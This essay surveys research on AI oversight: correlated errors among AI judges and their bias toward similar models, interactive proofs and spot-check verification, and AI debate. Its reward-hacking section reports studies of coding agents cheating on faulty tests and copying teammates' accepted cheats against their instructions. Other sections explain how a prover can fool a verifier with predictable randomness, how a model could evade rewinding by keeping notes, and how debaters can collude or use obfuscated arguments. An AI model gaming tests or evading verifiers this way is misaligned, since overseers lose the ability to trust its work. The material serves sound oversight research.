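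*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but shared errors make a vote among models less reliable whatever their cause.

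Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost to a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, their votes vary about as much as those of

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6.

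All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. This suggests a minimum error rate of about 5% for that panel on that task. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the 51 may be disputed cases rather than clear mistakes.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions and programs were correct. They estimated the correlation between the hidden tendencies behind these yes-or-no votes. It averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. In their simplest model, a majority of unlimited size still errs with probability

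Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*),

where *p* is each judge's accuracy, *ρ* is this hidden correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 95% and *ρ* at 0.6, the floor is 1.7%.

### Judges that favour similar models

An overseer can also share errors with the model it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

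*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. Adjusting for it matters because two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance.

Nine judges then marked written answers from other models without seeing the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They acknowledge that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

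Kim and colleagues describe how a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. The judge also can't recognise a right answer that contradicts its own mistake, so it underrates models more accurate than itself. Both errors are a problem for a chain in which each overseer judges a stronger model.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for pairs that failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict, giving more weight to easy questions.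 Judges were more likely to approve wrong answers from models with which they shared such failures (correlation about 0.5).

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that AI overseers share errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures.

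More recent models show it too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked several groups of judges to choose the better reply in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
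| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

Voting among GPT, Claude and Grok reduced the error rate only from about 8% to 6.7%. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 2%.

Stronger judges appear to make fewer shared mistakes in total, even though their errors are more correlated. The averages in the table imply that two of the small models are both wrong on about 16% of pairs, compared with about 5% for two of the GPT, Claude and Grok models. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. This would explain why shared mistakes become rarer but make up a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

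The pattern has exceptions. On 300 pairs of replies about safety, Hossain and colleagues found that the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the small models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of the two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, though it used only 62 questions.

### When wrong labels cancel

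Shared errors also determine how much harm wrong verdicts do when another model trains on them. Training on majority-vote labels can improve a model even when many of the labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains this by looking at all the questions in a training batch together.

Each question pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the update is the sum of these pushes. Suppose a share *ε* of the *B* questions in a batch have wrong majority labels. Let *R* be the size of the resulting sideways push, relative to the update that true labels would give. The paper proves that

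*R*² = *ε* (*s*ₑ²/*s*_g²) × [1 + (*εB* − 1)*ρ*ₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*_g].

Here *s*ₑ and *s*_g are the typical sizes of the sideways errors and of the pushes from true labels. The numbers *ρ*ₑ and *ρ*_g measure how much the pushes in each group share a direction, with 0 meaning no common direction.

If the errors have no common direction (*ρ*ₑ = 0), they cancel more fully in larger batches, and *R* approaches zero however many labels are wrong. If *ρ*ₑ is positive, *R* approaches a floor of *ε*(*s*ₑ/*s*_g)√(*ρ*ₑ/*ρ*_g). For example, suppose 30% of labels are wrong, *ρ*_g is 0.02, and the typical sizes *s*ₑ and *s*_g are equal. If *ρ*ₑ is zero, *R* falls from 0.22 in a batch of 256 questions to 0.08 in a batch of 2,560. If *ρ*ₑ is also 0.02, *R* falls only from 0.35 to 0.31, and its floor is 0.30.

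The researchers tested this on three Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the cosine between the average updates from majority labels and from true labels, which is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the cosine was within about 0.01 of 1 for all five models. In one model's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. Each question contributed less than 1% of the change in its own answer, so the other questions outweighed its wrong label.

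The researchers then flipped some of the true marks for right and wrong solutions, either at random or by a shared rule that targeted the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the cosine with the true update for the smallest Qwen model.

| Share of marks flipped | Random flips | Flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
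| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Flipping 30% of judgments at random leaves the direction of the average update intact but shrinks it to 40% of its size. Flipping the same percentage according to the shared rule turns the update slightly away from the right direction. An overseer that often makes unrelated mistakes can therefore be a better teacher than one that makes fewer mistakes but always favours, say, long answers.

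Training on true labels still improves accuracy more than training on majority labels. After 20 steps, the accuracy of one model's majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels, but only to 77.2% with majority labels. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap in an earlier comparison. Errors from successive updates also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. The full training runs were short and used only one model. The researchers expect majority labels to fail where a misconception affects many questions, or where training repeats the same questions until the errors accumulate.

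### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can share errors from the start, and they can also pass errors on when they read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. In most team experiments, agents could also read their teammates' code, with a label showing whether it had passed the visible tests and been accepted.

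When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any earlier work to read. A further experiment showed that this increase came from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who could see a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. Cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those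 who had not seen one.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, some of them on a triangular grid like a cellular automaton. Each agent saw six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Under Toom's rule, one wrong neighbour can't change a cell that agrees with its other neighbour, but here a single cheat could spread because it gave other agents a working way to get around the test. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

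Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Early correction is also more effective against lock-in during majority-vote training.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The agents were also writing code rather than judging it. The results are still a good reason to have overseers reach their own verdicts before reading anyone else's.

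### A flaw in common weights

Copies of one model use the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median hidden correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples barely improved on a single vote. Random sampling changed how the model worded its answers but usually not which cases it got wrong.

A flaw in those weights is more like a wrong rule than a transient fault, which leaves a cell's rule intact. The flaw changes how the model judges, so the model repeats the mistake whenever a similar case comes up. The copies that are supposed to correct the mistake have the same flaw. Running the model again or adding more copies doesn't remove it, and the theorems about transient faults don't cover it.

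The resemblance is imperfect because a flawed model may still judge a reworded version of the same case correctly. The self-correcting programs described earlier similarly replace a difficult input with random ones, but they rely on a known equation that connects the answers. A flaw in shared weights also has an advantage over random faults, because a developer who finds it can repair every copy at once by retraining the model.

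### How much diversity helps

Using different models is the natural way to reduce shared errors, but choosing models from different companies may not be enough. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07.

Less correlated judges can also be less accurate. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the group's effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A group of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On the safety pairs, however, the eleven-model group had the most accurate majority of any group tested, at 71.3%.

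Diverse models may be more useful for finding possible answers than for voting on them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option. A reliable outside check could pick out many of the right answers that the vote missed.

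Diversity can help in training too. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes.

Weighting judges' votes has had mixed results. Kuai and colleagues gained 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority by giving less weight to judges that shared failures with one another or with the model under review. For Kohli's panel, standard weighting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the right answers.

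Overall correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues changed some reference answers to simulate failures concentrated among judges sensitive to the order of the replies. The correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made them look more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors, and their own methods need about 100. A set of 100 is enough to reveal common failures but not rare ones. If all the overseers fail on the same 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those cases. About 300 trusted examples with no joint failures are needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

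## What an interactive proof assumes about its verifier

Asking the same model again often produces the same mistake, so repeated checks may remove few errors. Interactive proofs avoid this problem because the verifier asks random questions. The chance that a false claim survives depends on the verifier's random choices, whatever the prover does.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, define an interactive proof by two conditions:

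- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, some prover strategy makes the verifier accept with probability 1.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most *δ*, whatever strategy the prover uses and however much computing power it has.

The number *δ* is the soundness error. Completeness assumes that the prover follows the protocol, because one that doesn't may fail to prove a true statement. Soundness holds even if the prover cheats, provided the verifier carries out every check and makes random choices the prover cannot predict.

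A verifier that accepts everything has perfect completeness and a soundness error of 1. A soundness theorem can't prevent this, because it applies only to a verifier that follows the protocol.

### A sum checked at one random point

The sum-check protocol, a building block of many interactive proofs, shows how this works. Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x*² + 3*xy* + 2*y*

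over the four inputs in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the true sum is 9. One round has three steps:

1. The prover sends a quadratic *s*(*X*), which should equal *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1). An honest prover sends 2*X*² + 3*X* + 2.
2. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) equals the claimed sum. Here 2 + 7 = 9.
3. The verifier picks a random *r* from 0 to 100 and checks that *s*(*r*) equals *g*(*r*, 0) + *g*(*r*, 1). If *r* is 7, both sides are 20.

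A prover that claims the sum is 10 must send a quadratic whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, so it can't send the true quadratic. Two different quadratics agree on at most two of the 101 possible values of *r*. The false claim therefore goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

This guarantee fails if the prover can predict *r*. A prover that knows *r* will be 7 can send 2*X*² + 34*X* + 88. Its values at 0 and 1 are 88 and 23, which add up to 10 modulo 101, and its value at 7 is 20, the same as the true quadratic's. The verifier then performs every check correctly and accepts a false sum.

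The verifier could easily add four terms directly, but the method also works for sums far too long for it to compute. With more variables, the right-hand side in step 3 is also a long sum, so the prover proves it in another round. For 30 variables the original sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of *g*. Each round gives a cheating prover another chance to escape detection, so if *g* is at most quadratic in each variable, the soundness error can reach 60 divided by the modulus. With a modulus of 101 that is 59%, so practical protocols use much larger moduli.

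### Why repetition needs fresh coins

If the verifier runs the two-variable example five times, choosing a new *r* each time, a false claim passes all five with probability at most (2/101)⁵, or about three in a billion. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a protocol with a soundness error of 1/3. The verifier accepts only if every run succeeds, so *R* runs reduce the error to 3^(−*R*), and 26 runs bring it below one in a trillion.

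If the verifier reuses its random coin flips, the second run repeats the first. A false claim that passes once then passes every time, so more runs don't lower the probability of error. The prover can be the same flawed model in every run as long as the verifier uses fresh coin flips, because only the verifier's choices have to be independent.

A cheating prover must also not get unlimited private attempts. Some proof systems remove the conversation by having the prover compute the challenges itself from a hash, or scrambled summary, of its own messages. A cheating prover can then try different messages until one produces a favourable challenge. Flock, a system of this kind that Guan and colleagues compared with their own method, has default settings that aim to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ units of work. Guan and colleagues consider a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, sufficient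 when a live verifier sees every attempt.

Requiring every run to succeed can be too strict if an honest prover sometimes fails. A prover that succeeds in 99% of runs would complete all 26 only 77% of the time. The verifier can instead require most runs to succeed, as long as honest provers succeed much more often than cheating ones.

### How weak the verifier can be

The best-known theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, shows that two classes of problems are identical. IP contains the problems whose answers a verifier can check by interactive proof in polynomial time, meaning that the verifier's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length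 when both sides play perfectly.

For oversight, the trusted part could therefore be a short program that does arithmetic and generates random numbers, while the prover could be far more capable and entirely hostile. In the theorem, the honest prover may use unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum later developed "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier can take little longer than it needs to read the input. These proofs work best for computations that split into many parallel parts.

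### When the computation consults people

All of this applies to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts a long legal contract, where human judgement determines whether each passage is right. The paper represents that judgement as an oracle, which answers a query in one step without revealing how it reached the answer. An oracle can also represent a web search or a sensor.

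The prover's queries represent its predictions of what people would say. The verifier's queries represent answers from real people, so the number of verifier queries measures how much human work the protocol needs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false for some oracles. The usual method fails when the verifier has no formula to evaluate. In the worked example, the verifier could evaluate *g* at 7, although the claim concerned only the inputs 0 and 1, because it had a formula for *g*. A person can say whether a clause is acceptable, but no formula extends that judgement to inputs that aren't clauses.

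No other method can fix this for every oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that when an oracle's answers are random but fixed, some computations of *t* steps require the verifier to make a number of queries proportional to *t*. The verifier then saves little over doing the computation itself. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the verifier only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

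Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 10,000 of its clauses are acceptable, and exactly one is bad. A cheating prover can send the same messages an honest prover would send if that clause were fine. Those messages give the verifier no reason to pick that clause, so a verifier that asks people to judge 100 clauses has about a 1% chance of finding the bad one.

Human judgements are not random, so the theorem doesn't rule out protocols that rely on some special structure. For example, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the verifier in Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one query, at a random point. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but a person's judgement can't be queried in this way. Protocols with two opposed provers avoid the obstacle by assuming that one prover is honest.

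### Spot-checking a robust computation

Chen and colleagues need neither a second prover nor an honest one if the computation is robust. A computation is *ε*-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol for this case works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question and answer. It sends the verifier a hash of the list, which commits it to those entries.
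2. The prover proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right. This step doesn't consult the oracle, so existing proof methods work.
3. The verifier picks 2/*ε* entries at random, puts those questions to the oracle, and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

If the claimed result is false, more than a share *ε* of the listed answers must be wrong. The probability that the sample misses all of them is at most

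(1 − *ε*)^(2/*ε*) ≤ *e*⁻² ≈ 13.5%.

With *ε* at 5%, the verifier asks 40 questions, whether the full computation involved a thousand or a million. Five independent checks, 200 questions in total, reduce the chance of missing every error to about 0.004%. The prover must commit to the list before the verifier chooses the sample, or it could put right answers only where the verifier will look.

The table compares this protocol with others at a target soundness error of 2^(−*σ*). Query counts marked "about" omit constants and slowly growing factors.

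| Protocol | Requirement | Oracle queries | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, with a hash | robust computation | 2/*ε* per check | provers with limited computing power |
| Chen and colleagues, all questions fixed in advance | robust computation | about *σ*/*ε* | any prover |
| Chen and colleagues, questions in *d* successive stages | robust computation | about *σd*/*ε* | any prover |
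| Chen and colleagues, polynomial oracle | low-degree oracle | 1 | provers with limited computing power |
| Guan and colleagues | robust computation | about *σ*/*ε* | any prover that the verifier can rewind |

Guan and colleagues use a developer's ability to save a model's state and restore it later. The verifier asks one question, restores the model to its earlier state, and asks the next. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first question because it has no record of it. Restoring the state replaces the hash, so the method doesn't rely on cryptographic assumptions that AI systems may learn to break. The method fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

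The researchers tested the protocol on votes about which digit a handwritten image showed. The oracle was a small classifier that used six pixels at a time and was right 59.4% of the time. The largest computation queried it about 67 million times, but the verifier typically needed only 80 queries for a soundness error of about one in a trillion. However, the researchers chose images for which the vote had a comfortable margin. They also acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many six-pixel views itself. The protocol is therefore most useful for robust computations that do more than count, such as those that choose later questions based on earlier answers.

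It is unclear how many important tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that a result means little if it depends on every human answer being right, since people make mistakes. They suggest adding robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, but this may not help with the contract. If five people judge each of its 10,000 clauses, changing three of the 50,000 answers can still reverse the result. The computation tolerates only two arbitrary errors, so *ε* is 0.004% and the formula gives 50,000 queries, the same number as asking all five people about every clause.

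### What still has to be trusted

The spot check depends on the value of *ε*. Suppose a verifier assumes that reversing the result requires changing 5% of the answers, when slightly more than 0.1% is enough. Its 40 questions would then expose a cheat of that smaller size only about 4% of the time.

The verifier must also trust the oracle, because a sound proof establishes only what the computation would return if people answered its questions. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of clause, their spot check will not catch the same misjudgement in the prover's list. Someone also has to specify the computation, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe.

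Completeness is also a problem in practice, because the theorems give the honest prover access to the same oracle as the verifier, while a real model can only predict people's answers. If 2% of its predictions are wrong, a sample of 40 contains at least one error 55% of the time, so a verifier that rejects any mismatch would reject more than half of the model's honest proofs. Allowing a few mismatches would help, but the verifier would then need a larger sample to distinguish an honest prover with a 2% error rate from a dishonest one with a 5% rate.

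*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) avoids the need for robustness by having the oracle's operator digitally sign each answer. The prover can then prove that it used genuine answers throughout. The verifier has to trust the operator to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. This method suits a database or a laboratory better than human judgement, because people would have to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer. A model's prediction of their answers wouldn't be enough.

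### An AI verifier approved by an earlier proof

An AI system could itself serve as the verifier if an earlier proof established that it was sound. Suppose a trusted program checks a proof that model A is a sound verifier. Model A then checks the same claim about model B, and so on for *k* levels. Let *δ*ᵢ be the soundness error of a sound verifier at level *i*. If the chain goes wrong, there must be a first level at which the verifier accepts a false claim. All the earlier claims were true, so the verifier at that level is sound and makes this mistake with probability at most *δ*ᵢ. The probability that the chain goes wrong anywhere is therefore at most

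*δ*₁ + *δ*₂ + … + *δ*ₖ.

Ten levels with an error of 1% each have a total error of at most 10%. With an error of 1/3 each, the bound reaches 100% at three levels and is useless. But repeating the protocol at each level reduces the error quickly. Keeping the total below one in a trillion over a million levels takes 38 runs per level of a protocol with error 1/3, compared with 26 runs for a single level. Chen and colleagues add up errors the same way within their protocol for questions in *d* stages, setting a stricter target for each stage to limit the total.

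This chain doesn't repair errors, and neither does the nested oversight that Engels and colleagues studied. But the chain's designer can choose how rare errors are, because a verifier's soundness error depends on the protocol and the number of runs, while a Guard's failure rate depends on the models' abilities.

Proving that a model is a sound verifier is much harder than adding up the errors. Soundness has to hold against every prover, and even if the model applies the rules correctly in 99.9% of test conversations, a cheating prover could steer it towards the remaining 0.1%. If the length of a conversation is limited, a computer could in principle check the model's behaviour in every possible conversation, using little memory by checking them one at a time. The claim that the model is sound is therefore in PSPACE, so it has an interactive proof. But with the general method, the honest prover's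 work may grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, which makes the proof impractical for a large language model.

Cryptographers already build chains of proofs that ordinary programs verify. In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner describe recursive composition, in which a prover proves the result of a computation that includes checking an earlier proof. Barbara and colleagues note that the usual security analysis covers only a fixed number of links, because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the length of the chain. They also prove that such chains are impossible for general computations that consult a random oracle.

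If the claims are purely mathematical, an AI verifier may be unnecessary, since the original trusted program can check every level itself. An AI verifier is more attractive where checking requires judgement, but "A judges contracts as people would" is not a mathematical claim. Proving it would require consulting people, with all the limits that apply to oracles. If A then answers the spot checks in their place, later proofs establish only what follows from A's judgements.

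No earlier proof supports the first verifier. If it accepts everything, *δ*₁ is 1 and the bound on the whole chain is useless, however reliable the later levels are. The first level therefore depends on people's reasons for trusting the verifier's program, the machine that runs it and the source of its coins. It also depends on whoever wrote the definition of a sound verifier that A had to meet.

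## What debate assumes about the debaters and the judge

A dishonest prover can hide one bad clause among the 10,000 in a contract because nothing in its messages shows the verifier where to look. A second AI system that has read the contract can point to the clause, so a person only has to judge that one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned this idea into a method for training AI systems, called debate, in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

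### One line of argument

In the basic game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a weaker judge, such as a person, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. After training on many such games, a model can give its answer without a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check Bob's claim without comparing beaches or weather. If Alice then switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska.

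A debate follows a single path through a possibly enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments. That path is informative only if both debaters choose their best reply at every turn. Similarly, a beginner who doesn't understand the moves in a Go game between two professionals can tell from the score which player is probably stronger.

### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. Alice can win a debate of *n* statements on question *q* if

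∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 1.

Alice can always win if she has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, for every reply *x*₂ by Bob, she has a further statement *x*₃, and so on, until the judge decides for her. Debates with one statement cover the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debates cover all of PSPACE.

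For example, suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range. At least one count must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this until a single number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
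| 51–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

The judge does a few additions and checks that 51 is 3 × 17. A debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would need only 1,000 halvings.

A single prover can also convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but that method relies on formulas, and there is no formula for human judgement. Debate doesn't need one, because the opposing debater finds the error and the judge settles only the last point in dispute.

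The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of *s* simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name and three values, which comes to log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. More generally, an efficient debate can decide a problem exactly when the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. These results limit how much the judge has to read, but they don't make its judgments about what it reads more accurate.

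### What has to be true of the debaters

The debaters need roughly equal ability, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest having one model play both sides. This equalises their skill but also gives them the same blind spots. If the model can't detect a certain kind of flaw, neither side will point it out to the judge.

The debaters also need to be real opponents. If both were rewarded whenever both seemed honest, they could collude on lies that fit together, and nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward. Opposition can also fade during training. Once both debaters are always honest, they may lose the ability to expose a lie, and the next one to lie would then win.

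Debate depends above all on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They tested it with the six-pixel digit classifier that Guan and colleagues later used as an oracle, which is right 59.4% of the time on random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit beforehand.

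That is good evidence for settings where the debaters can't fake what they show, since neither side could lie about a pixel. Verbal arguments make deception easier, and the debates between language models in the nested-oversight experiments gave more mixed results.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. No real system can count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by any known method, so an honest debater could lose just because the honest strategy takes more computation than it can do. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this problem for computations that a debater can write out in full. The honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than the computation itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

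For the contract, the simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including a predicted human verdict on each of the 10,000 clauses.
2. Bob either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If it is a verdict on a clause, a person reads the clause and answers.

If people always answer the same question the same way, one human judgment is enough to settle a debate about the whole contract. The number of questions people must answer stays constant, however long the computation is.

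Human verdicts usually vary, so a second version uses probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude studies with clear flaws. For one study, she predicts that three-quarters of people would find such a flaw. The debaters then draw "yes" with probability 0.75 or "no" with probability 0.25, and continue the debate from that answer. To make the draw, each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if the fractional part of the sum is below 0.75, so neither can fix the result alone. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 1.3, and the fractional part, 0.3, gives "yes".

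If Bob thinks Alice's prediction of three-quarters is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people whether they see a flaw in that study. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to her prediction.

### How much judge error this tolerates

The version with probabilities works only if small errors in single steps barely change the final answer. Suppose two groups of people answer the questions, and their chances of saying "yes" differ by at most *ε* on each question. A computation is *K*-Lipschitz if its chance of ending in "yes" then differs by less than *Kε* between the two groups.

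The number of questions people must answer grows in proportion to *K*², regardless of how many steps the computation has. An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority result of repeated debates can raise this as high as needed. But with the constants in the published protocol, people would have to answer the disputed question about 20 million times even when *K* = 1. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the number of questions grows, but not for estimating how many would be needed in practice.

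The same condition roughly shows how accurate the judges must be. The theorem covers computations that reach the right answer with probability at least two-thirds. If people's answers differ from ideal judgement by at most *ε*, that probability stays above one half as long as *Kε* is no more than one-sixth. People can therefore be off by almost 17 percentage points on every question if *K* = 1, but only by about 1.7 points if *K* = 10.

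The contract is a bad case for the protocol. If each clause has a 0.01% chance of being mistakenly rejected, a perfect contract of 10,000 clauses passes only 37% of the time. Its *K* is about 10,000, so the protocol would need more human answers than reading every clause would.

The margin also applies to the largest error on any question, so a low average error doesn't help. Someone who always misjudges one type of clause is off by 100 points on that type, and the condition then provides no guarantee.

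### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters often can't write out every step of an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument short enough for an AI system to check can become far too long when written in a form that people can check. The debaters then have to break a claim into parts and expand only the part in dispute, as they did with the primes.

This creates a new way to cheat, which Barnes and Christiano identified in experiments with human debaters (*Debate update*). Suppose *x* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that *x* is not prime, but no efficient method for finding its factors is known. Alice claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to √*x* into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. Bob has to guess, and then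 guess again each time Alice divides the range he chose into ten more. The probability that he chooses the range containing the factor in all of the first five rounds is one in 100,000.

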